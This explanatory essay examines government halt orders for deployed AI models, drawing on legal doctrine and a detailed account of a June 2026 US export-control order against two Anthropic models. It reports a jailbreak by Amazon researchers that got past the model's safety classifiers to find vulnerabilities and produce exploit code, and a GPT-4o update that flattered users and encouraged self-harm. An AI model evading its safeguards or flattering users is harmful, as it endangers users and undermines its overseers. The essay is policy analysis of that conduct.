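# Should AI developers exercise judgment when governments order a deployed system halted?

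## What a halt order is and where the developer stands

A halt order is a binding government instruction to suspend, restrict or modify an AI system that is already in use. Officials can rarely carry out the order themselves because a company operates the system, so someone there has to read the order and act on it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent such an order to Anthropic, an American AI developer, which took its two newest models offline for every customer within hours.

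People disagree about how much the company should think before acting on a halt order. On one view, the company is like a bailiff, who carries out a court's judgment without asking whether it is right. On another, the company should use what it knows, because it understands its system far better than any official does, and the official may be mistaken or acting out of spite. Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice for clerks, sheriffs and tax collectors, and their terms apply fairly well, though not completely, to AI developers.

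### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most developers of the strongest commercial models keep the file on servers that they or their cloud partners control. Customers of these hosted models send requests over the internet and get answers back, but never hold a copy of the weights. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that ordinary users of Anthropic's models would not notice an export control on the weights, since the weights stay where they are.

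A developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems. A government could in principle seize the data centre or cut its power, but that would also stop everything else running there. It also wouldn't let officials take narrower action, such as disabling one capability or cutting off one group of users.

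Many developers rent their machines from a cloud company, which makes the cloud company a second point of control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators use these companies as intermediaries, much as aviation rules require airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. A cloud company could decline to run an unlicensed model, cut a customer's computing power or disable a system that breaks the rules. But it has less precise control than the developer. According to the paper, a provider can probably tell what type of work a customer is running and how much computing it uses, but cannot verify much more without seeing the customer's code and data. It could therefore stop a model but would struggle to stop one use of it. A developer can also withdraw a model from several companies' platforms at once. When Anthropic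 withdrew its model Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry and GitHub Copilot all lost it, as The State of AI reported in *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026).

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use two OpenAI products to contrast hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

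An order to halt an open-weight model would still have some effect. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A firm that runs the model as a paid service can shut the service down. But copies already on other people's machines keep working, and the developer cannot see how they are used or make their owners install a corrected version. Watermarks and digital fingerprints may help investigators trace a copy to its source, but they do not stop anyone from using it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that both are harder to sustain once the weights are public. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, concludes that a power to switch models off applies fully only to hosted models with closed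 weights, and that any required evaluation of an open-weight model should take place before its weights are published.

This limits what a halt order can achieve even against a hosted model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. Halting a hosted model ends one company's service, but a model with comparable capabilities may already be available for download, or may be soon.

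### What an order can demand

An order to suspend stops the model for everyone. An order to restrict leaves it running but blocks some users or uses, or slows it down. An order to modify changes the system itself, for instance by disabling a capability, adding a safeguard or restoring an earlier version.

Recent legal texts mix the three. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require large developers to keep the technical means to stop a model from producing output, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring milder steps: throttling the model, disabling a capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose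 model to take mitigation measures, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

The wording of an order does not determine which of these happens. The June 2026 order was worded as a restriction, since it barred only foreign nationals from the two models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so the restriction became a suspension for everyone.

Governments also make informal requests, which have no legal force of their own, even when backed by a threat, but can accomplish a great deal. During the Second World War, the telegraph company Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of all international cables under a handshake agreement, and it continued for thirty years after the war with no legal basis, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter on technology companies and surveillance. A request also came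 first in the Anthropic case. According to the government's account, as relayed by Rozenshtein, officials asked the company to fix a vulnerability or pull the model, the company refused, and the binding letter followed.

A demand is an order if a legal power behind it obliges the company to act. The wording of the law is a poor guide to whether such a power exists. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's AI Office can use the article to require them.

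### Ministerial and discretionary acts

American law has a pair of terms for the choice between carrying out an instruction and judging it. The classic source is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). President John Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, and the signed and sealed commission needed only delivery. The next administration's Secretary of State, James Madison, withheld it. Marbury asked the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to perform a duty. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that some acts of a cabinet officer belong to the President's political discretion, and courts may not examine them. Where a law assigns the officer a specific duty and a person's rights depend on it, a court may step in. The test was the nature of the act and had nothing to do with the rank of the official. (Marbury still lost, because the Court found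 that it had no jurisdiction to issue the writ.)

Lawyers still use the definition of a ministerial duty that the Supreme Court gave in *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). A ministerial duty is a simple, definite one that the law imposes under conditions that are admitted or proved, leaving the official nothing to decide. Mississippi had asked the Court to forbid President Andrew Johnson to enforce the Reconstruction Acts, which placed ten Southern states under military districts, and argued that his task was merely ministerial. The Court disagreed, because choosing generals and deciding how many troops they needed required judgment.

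Both cases concern what a court may compel an official to do. The doctrine also protects a person who obeys an order, which matters more to someone who receives one. In *Erskine v. Hohnbach* (1871), a federal collector had seized a man's property to satisfy a tobacco tax, and the owner sued the collector and denied ever owing the tax. The U.S. Supreme Court called the collector's duties "purely ministerial", meaning that he could neither revise the assessment nor refuse to enforce it. But an order that was "regular on its face", from an official with power over the subject, protected him fully, even if that official had made serious errors in reaching it.

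The officer had no protection when the document itself showed that the court had no jurisdiction, as Judge Marcy wrote in *Savacool v. Boughton*, an earlier New York case. Under *Abbott v. Yost*, the officer acts "at his peril" if the defect is visible on the page, but not if finding it would require outside evidence. So even the lowest-ranking ministerial officer had to read the paper before acting on it.

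A developer in a ministerial role carries out a valid order without judging whether it is wise, while one in a discretionary role may weigh the order's merits and decline or alter it. The old cases fit AI developers imperfectly because a company is not an official. A tax collector had no stake in the tax, but a developer loses revenue and customers when its model is halted, and so has a motive to find fault with the order. The order also affects the developer's own property, which puts the developer in the position of both collector and taxpayer. The collector could not question the assessment, but the taxpayer could appeal to the Commissioner of Internal Revenue or sue. The ministerial role therefore doesn't prevent a company from switching off its model as ordered and immediately going to court.

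The legal protection is weaker as well. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2026, detainees had sued a private prison company over its cleaning and work policies, and the company argued that the immigration authorities had authorised them. As the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026), a contractor acting under validly conferred government authority has a defence to liability, but it does not share the state's immunity from being sued. If a judge rejects the defence before trial, the contractor ordinarily has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. The defence also depends on whether the conduct was lawful, which seems a stricter test than the one in *Erskine*, where a tax collector needed only a paper that looked right. And it concerns firms that the government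 hires, so a developer that is ordered to halt a system without being under contract might need a statute to give it any comparable protection.

### Four designs

A developer's response to a halt order can range from pure execution to free judgment, and four designs mark points along that range. Suppose a developer receives a one-page letter at five in the afternoon. It carries an official's signature, cites a statute, and orders the company to suspend a named model for all users, but gives no reasons.

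- Under automatic execution, the developer switches the model off on receipt, and nobody there asks whether the letter is genuine or valid.
- Under a facial check, the developer confirms from the letter alone that it is authentic, comes from an official with the power to issue it and is complete, and then switches the model off.
- Under a manifest-illegality exception, the developer switches the model off unless any competent reader would see that the order is plainly unlawful, as it would be if the letter said that the model must stay off until the company fired the governor's critics.
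- Under full review of the merits, the developer asks for the evidence, weighs the danger against the harm of a shutdown, and may refuse the order or carry out only part of it.

Automatic execution and the facial check both keep the developer in a ministerial role, though the facial check more closely matches what the nineteenth-century courts expected of their officers. Full review gives the developer a fully discretionary role. The manifest-illegality exception is harder to classify because it requires some legal judgment about what the order commands, but none about whether the order is a good idea. In most cases it would produce the same result as a facial check. The choice among these designs depends largely on whether one fears a bad order more than a slow response to a good one.

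### Where judgment enters

The designs cover only whether to comply. A company that never refuses an order still has to decide how fast and how broadly to act, whether to contest the order, and what to tell the public.

Past government demands for user data give some idea of how much room this leaves. Rozenshtein calls companies such as Google and Facebook "surveillance intermediaries" because they stand between the police and people's personal information. *Cooperation or Resistance?* summarizes his work as showing that these companies must obey the law on such demands but still choose how critically to examine each one, how far to slow it down by insisting on procedure, and whether to fight it. In 2006 Google refused a US government subpoena for millions of users' search queries and eventually handed over only part of what the government wanted. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with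 similar subpoenas without objection.

When an order is broad, company staff have to exercise judgment even if they don't want to. *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, a study in the *Virginia Law Review*, draws on 47 interviews with company staff who process search warrants and with the investigators and prosecutors who write them. The investigators often didn't know the companies' systems, so they described the data they wanted in vague or outdated terms. Company staff then had to work out what a warrant meant and narrow it to a task they could perform. They were mostly trying to get through the work, not to help or hinder the police, and they sometimes produced more or less than the warrant called for. Halt orders differ from search warrants, but an order to disable a model's "hacking capability" would probably leave a company's engineers with the same problem.

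Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 shows that a developer can use its own judgment more on some of the five decisions than on others. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day the order arrived, the company said that it was complying, that it was cutting off all users, not only foreign ones, that it thought the order was mistaken, and that it was working to restore access. It behaved almost exactly like the tax collector in deciding whether to comply, but used its own judgment freely in deciding what to tell the public.

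A legislature can leave these decisions to the developer or settle any of them by law. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a developer that received an emergency order would have to notify users as far as practicable. It could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the petition would not suspend the order.

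## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department had no shutdown statute to apply when it acted against Anthropic. On 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their strongest models for government review before release. The review was voluntary, and the order contained no mechanism for stopping a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Ten days later, officials wanted a model taken down. They first tried to arrange this by telephone, then turned to export control law.

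### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, of which Mythos 5 has fewer. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which about 200 firms used Mythos models to find weaknesses in software. It released Fable 5 to the public. When Fable 5's safeguards detected a question about hacking or biology, they passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

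US and British government testers had examined Fable before its launch. A person close to Anthropic said the US government had approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that the government knew of the planned release and did not object.

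Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two sides then quarrelled over Glasswing. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The White House says it threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before imposing any, according to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut the firm off without any such threat.

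The immediate cause of the order was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

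At 1:15 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security concern they did not define. This account comes from people briefed on the discussions, cited in *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls with senior officials that day. The deadline passed with both models still running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

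The deadline came in the phone call, not in the letter. As far as the reports show, nobody on the call cited a legal power to compel a shutdown, which would make it an informal request backed by a threat. The letter was a formal order. Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and relied on a 2018 export control statute, although specialists doubted that it covers models people use remotely.

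Lutnick warned in general terms that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. But Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and the company had to infer from conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the reason for the order.

### Two accounts of the calls

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, publicly made the government's claim that Anthropic would neither fix nor withdraw the model. "Dario refused", he wrote on X the next day, drawing on conversations with people inside and outside the administration. An unnamed senior White House official went further in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), calling the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

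According to the administration, Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling Fable, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Officials had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and government cybersecurity, about Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. They were baffled that Amodei, who had compared the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb, would keep a model with a known flaw in service.

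People close to Anthropic deny that anyone begged. One of them told Politico that the government simply set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat. Another source, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said the company never refused to fix anything. In its statement that night, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

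In both accounts, officials wanted the models down before any letter existed, Amodei argued that the flaw was small, and the models stayed up. The accounts differ on whether he refused to repair the flaw or only refused to switch Fable off while he learned more about it. Security experts told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that fixing a problem of this type would take weeks of research. If so, a Friday afternoon demand to fix or remove the model was in practice a demand to remove it. Amodei could have been willing to work on a repair and still have given an answer that officials heard as a refusal.

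Officials gave several reasons for the order, so it is also hard to know what would have satisfied the government. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the standoff. Another said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had got hold of Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). It is not clear that a patch to Fable would have met the last two concerns.

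Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks said the two matters were separate, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked them, writing the day after the order that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to throw the company out.

### What the jailbreak could do

The fullest technical account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. (Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.) Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.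 Kimi is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so no order to an American company could have taken this capability away from attackers.

Anthropic explains the result by how it designed Fable's safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor each conversation and block the model from answering when they detect a dangerous task. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a wide safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks some of the routine work blocked by that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies Amazon's technique as minor.

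The company had an interest in that conclusion, but people with less at stake reached similar ones. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. But administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, a much bigger claim that doesn't fit Moussouris's description of the report.

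A better argument for the order was that a hole in Fable's safeguards might eventually expose more than a hole in any other model's, because, as an administration official told Axios, no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had itself said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, and it had spent months telling the public how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus said in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers very little, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon a worse one might have followed. An official who feared a worse bypass could reasonably have wanted the model off while somebody checked.

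Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

According to Anthropic, government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account, not a statement from the center, but people briefed on the calls similarly told the New York Times that the department's review of Fable before the launch had raised no significant concerns. If both accounts are right, the department ordered the restriction against its own specialists' assessment, or at least without relying on it.

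### The terms of the return

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), an 18 June congressional letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office, called the action a significant new use of export control powers that raised important questions for the whole American AI industry.

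The talks later recovered. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei kept his distance. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei's distance had helped reduce friction. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to regain access to Mythos 5. He also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place.

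Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The public had been able to use Fable for a little over three days before the order, then lost access for more than eighteen days. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

As conditions of the models' return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. On X, he described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's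 "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. It promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Such a scale might have helped on 12 June, when one side called the flaw minor, the other called it a threat to national security, and they had no agreed way to compare the two assessments.

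Officials had asked Anthropic by telephone to fix the flaw or remove the models. This settlement went well beyond that, giving them a fix and undertakings about models that did not exist yet, backed by the threat of another order. Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", and each day it lasted put more pressure on Anthropic, which had just filed to sell shares to the public. The order may well have been justified as a safety measure, but it also put officials in a strong bargaining position.

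### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been out for only three days, and the figure seems to refer to how many people could have used it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using it, Nolan reported. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a wake-up call and warned that a country relying on others for its technology can find itself unplugged overnight. Both politicians were reacting in the first days, and neither put a figure on the harm.

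There is better evidence that the order damaged allied governments' cyber defences, though still no figures. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export controls were poorly suited to the purpose because allies were supposed to be using the models for defence just then. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* also reported that the loss of access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

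Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the order had told US security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system they depended on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum was meant to prevent at home.

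The order also had commercial costs. Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, wrote that the move was "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if it proved more than temporary, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners.

Security professionals objected most loudly. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatures that evening, and SC Media counted 126 the following week. At least 26 of the signatories were current or former chief security officers, and 21 were chief executives.

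The letter's signatories argued that Amazon's technique only allowed Fable to review code for security flaws, which defenders need to do constantly, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They concluded that taking Fable away would hurt defenders more than attackers. Even some people who opposed the order criticized the letter. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer accused some signatories of playing down abilities in Mythos that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security startup, noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos.

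### What Anthropic decided for itself

Anthropic used its own judgment most freely before the order was issued. Neither side disputes that it did not take the models down when officials asked. The claim that it refused to cooperate is much less certain, because it comes from Sacks and from officials who mostly spoke anonymously. The denial comes from the company's side and is also mostly anonymous.

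The company obeyed the letter, taking a little over four and a half hours to do so. Its own statement, press reports and the loss of service all confirm that it complied, and several sources give times that differ by only a few minutes.

The letter's text also shows that Anthropic halted more than Lutnick had ordered. Anthropic's stated reason was that it could not sort its users by nationality. That claim rests on the company's own account of its systems, and whether it could have complied more narrowly is partly an engineering question. The wider halt gave officials the complete shutdown they had asked for that afternoon, though the letter did not strictly require it.

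Anthropic publicly objected the same night, saying in a blog post that the process had not been transparent, fair, clear or grounded in technical facts. Axios reported that the post further irritated the administration, as did Anthropic's choice of an outside expert whom officials regarded as a partisan Democrat.

Anthropic and the government both confirm that they negotiated. Most of the bargaining was private, though Lutnick's letters record part of what they agreed. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court, but it handled the export order through almost daily meetings and kept both models offline until the government let them return.

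## Checking whether a demand is binding, and challenging it

A company can learn most of what it needs to know before obeying a halt order from the document itself, but usually not whether the order would survive in court. Anthropic's lawyers could have confirmed within an hour that Lutnick's letter looked like a valid order, but legal scholars were still arguing about its basis well over a week later.

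### The checks in order

A facial check can follow a fixed sequence, and the June letter shows what each step involves.

1. Who signed it? Lutnick did. The power belongs to his department's export control office, and the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025), names no particular official who has to sign. The same letter from the Treasury Secretary would have failed at this step.
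2. Under what power? The company looks up the cited provisions and asks whether they allow this kind of order, but not whether the facts justify one. Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute, and both let the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence.
3. To whom? Lutnick addressed the letter to Amodei, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub also offered Fable, and a company in their position would have to ask whether an order to the developer bound it too.
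4. Covering what? Lutnick named both models, so nobody had to guess which products he meant. It was much less clear which acts he had restricted, because a licence requirement applies to exports, and a conversation with a chatbot may not be one.
5. From when? The document was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence from that moment. A company has to keep that date separate from any deadline given by telephone, such as the 90 minutes in June.
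6. With what penalty? Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The law supports the warning: section 4819, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, makes it unlawful to violate an order issued under the export control statute. A demand that cites no power and no penalty is probably an informal request.
7. Is it authentic? The company can telephone the signatory's office, using a number it already has and not one printed on the letter. It makes sense to place this call first and do the reading while waiting for an answer. Senior officials had spent that Friday afternoon talking to Amodei, so a forgery was very unlikely. A small developer with no contacts in Washington would need to be more careful, since a forged order would be a cheap way to take a rival's product offline.

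The letter largely passes these checks, though the fourth is in some doubt. Anthropic couldn't determine that evening whether the facts supported the order or whether officials had followed the required procedure. Six days later, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, still didn't know. Their letter to Lutnick, which Rep. Liccardo's office published, contained twelve questions, including what evidence pointed to a military intelligence use, who had tested the models, whether other public models had the same abilities, what would get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

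Even with complete answers about the tests, Anthropic might not have known what standard it had to meet. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways of deciding when a model needs export controls. A government can ask whether the model gives adversaries something they can't already get elsewhere, which would make Anthropic's evidence about rival models a good defence. Or it can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, which would make that evidence irrelevant. Hoefer sees a serious case for the second approach, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But the government had published no standard, so a developer could not know which approach applied.

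### When a request becomes coercion

A company may refuse an informal request. Officials may ask, argue and criticise, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits what they may threaten.

The Supreme Court set this limit in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts that a Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors not to carry titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban books, but its notices to distributors mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the titles. The Court treated this as censorship, although no distributor had received a formal order.

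The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, she offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent guidance letters urging the companies she regulated to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The justices held unanimously that these claims, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test, in the passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is whether the official's conduct, in context, would reasonably come across as a threat to use government power to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had considered the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned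 consequences. Justice Neil Gorsuch called these factors only "guideposts", according to SCOTUSblog.

Context therefore matters a great deal. The Court relied on the private meeting to show that the later letters were threatening. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) calls this a little confusing, since only Lloyd's and the regulator knew about the meeting. That objection would be weaker in the Anthropic case, where the same company received both the calls and the letter.

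A court applying *Vullo* to the June calls would find some of the usual signs of a threat, such as a short deadline from officials who had the means to follow through. It would still need to find that the officials meant to punish or suppress speech. Their warning was probably ordinary regulatory pressure if they wanted to close a security hole, but probably unlawful if they wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising the administration. A developer can rarely tell officials' motives from a telephone call, so *Vullo* is more useful in a later lawsuit than when the demand arrives.

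*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such a lawsuit can be for anyone except the direct target. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, partly because they couldn't trace particular removals to particular government messages. The platforms had their own moderation policies and might have removed the posts anyway. The Court ruled on standing alone, so it didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

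An AI developer's customers could easily face the same difficulty. If the developer withdraws a model after a phone call, the government can call the withdrawal a business decision. A written order leaves much less doubt about the cause, so a developer has good reason to ask officials to put a demand in writing, even if it intends to comply.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick's letter cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation, and 50 U.S.C. 4817, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has regularly used such is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. But a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

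The regulation allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. These are China, Russia, Venezuela, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and a further group that includes Iran and North Korea. The regulation defines military intelligence use narrowly, as work on munitions and similar military items in support of such an agency. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, argues that the choice of this regulation seems odd because Lutnick barred all foreign nationals and didn't explain which intelligence use he feared.

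The regulation covers these agencies wherever they are located, and it covers the risk of diversion, so the government could answer that a worldwide licence requirement could stop a Chinese agency from opening an account in a third country. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful American software.

The statute fits the form of the letter better. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies", mentions interim controls imposed "by informing a person that a license is required". But it gives the Secretary this power over technology that the government has already identified under an earlier subsection, through a process that involves the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and includes a period for public comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had gone through this process, although they cited the wrong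 paragraph.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He testified that the letter had received no interagency review and had not needed one. He said that State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but that is-informed letters don't necessarily follow the same procedure. This seems right for the regulation, which requires no consultation. The problem with the statute remains, because it involves the departments earlier, in deciding which technologies to control at all.

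Kessler also denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks", he told the committee. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, that center's testers had praised Fable's safeguards.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If Anthropic lets a French engineer in San Francisco open Fable's weights, it has probably made an export to France. Lutnick's letter raised the question of whether Anthropic also makes an export when a French customer uses Fable for an ordinary task, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

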